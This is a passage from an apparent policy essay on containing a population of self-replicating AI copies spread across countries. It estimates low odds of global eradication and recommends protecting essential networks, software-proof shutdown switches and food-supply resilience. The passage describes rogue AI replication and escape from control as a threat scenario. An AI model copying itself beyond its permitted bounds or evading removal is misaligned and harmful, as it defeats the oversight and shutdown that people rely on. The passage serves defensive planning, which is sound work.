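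None of the published plans offers a credible way to eradicate a capable population of replicating AI spread across many countries. If 50 countries each had an independent 95% chance of removing every copy within their borders, the chance that all 50 would succeed would be about 8%. Under the earlier rule for choosing between eradication and containment, an attempt with so little chance of success would rarely be worthwhile.

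Governments would do better to protect essential networks and try to keep R below 1 elsewhere. Gruetzemacher recommends preparations that would help, such as fitting power plants with physical shutdown switches that no software can override and ensuring that food supplies could survive a network shutdown. Governments could make these preparations before knowing whether such a replicator is possible.

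Removal would be more likely to succeed if capable copies could run only on large groups of advanced chips. There are far fewer such sites than household devices, and governments can presumably identify most of their owners. Defenders would then have to deal with many known data centres at once, and success would depend mainly on whether all the owners acted before the copies moved.
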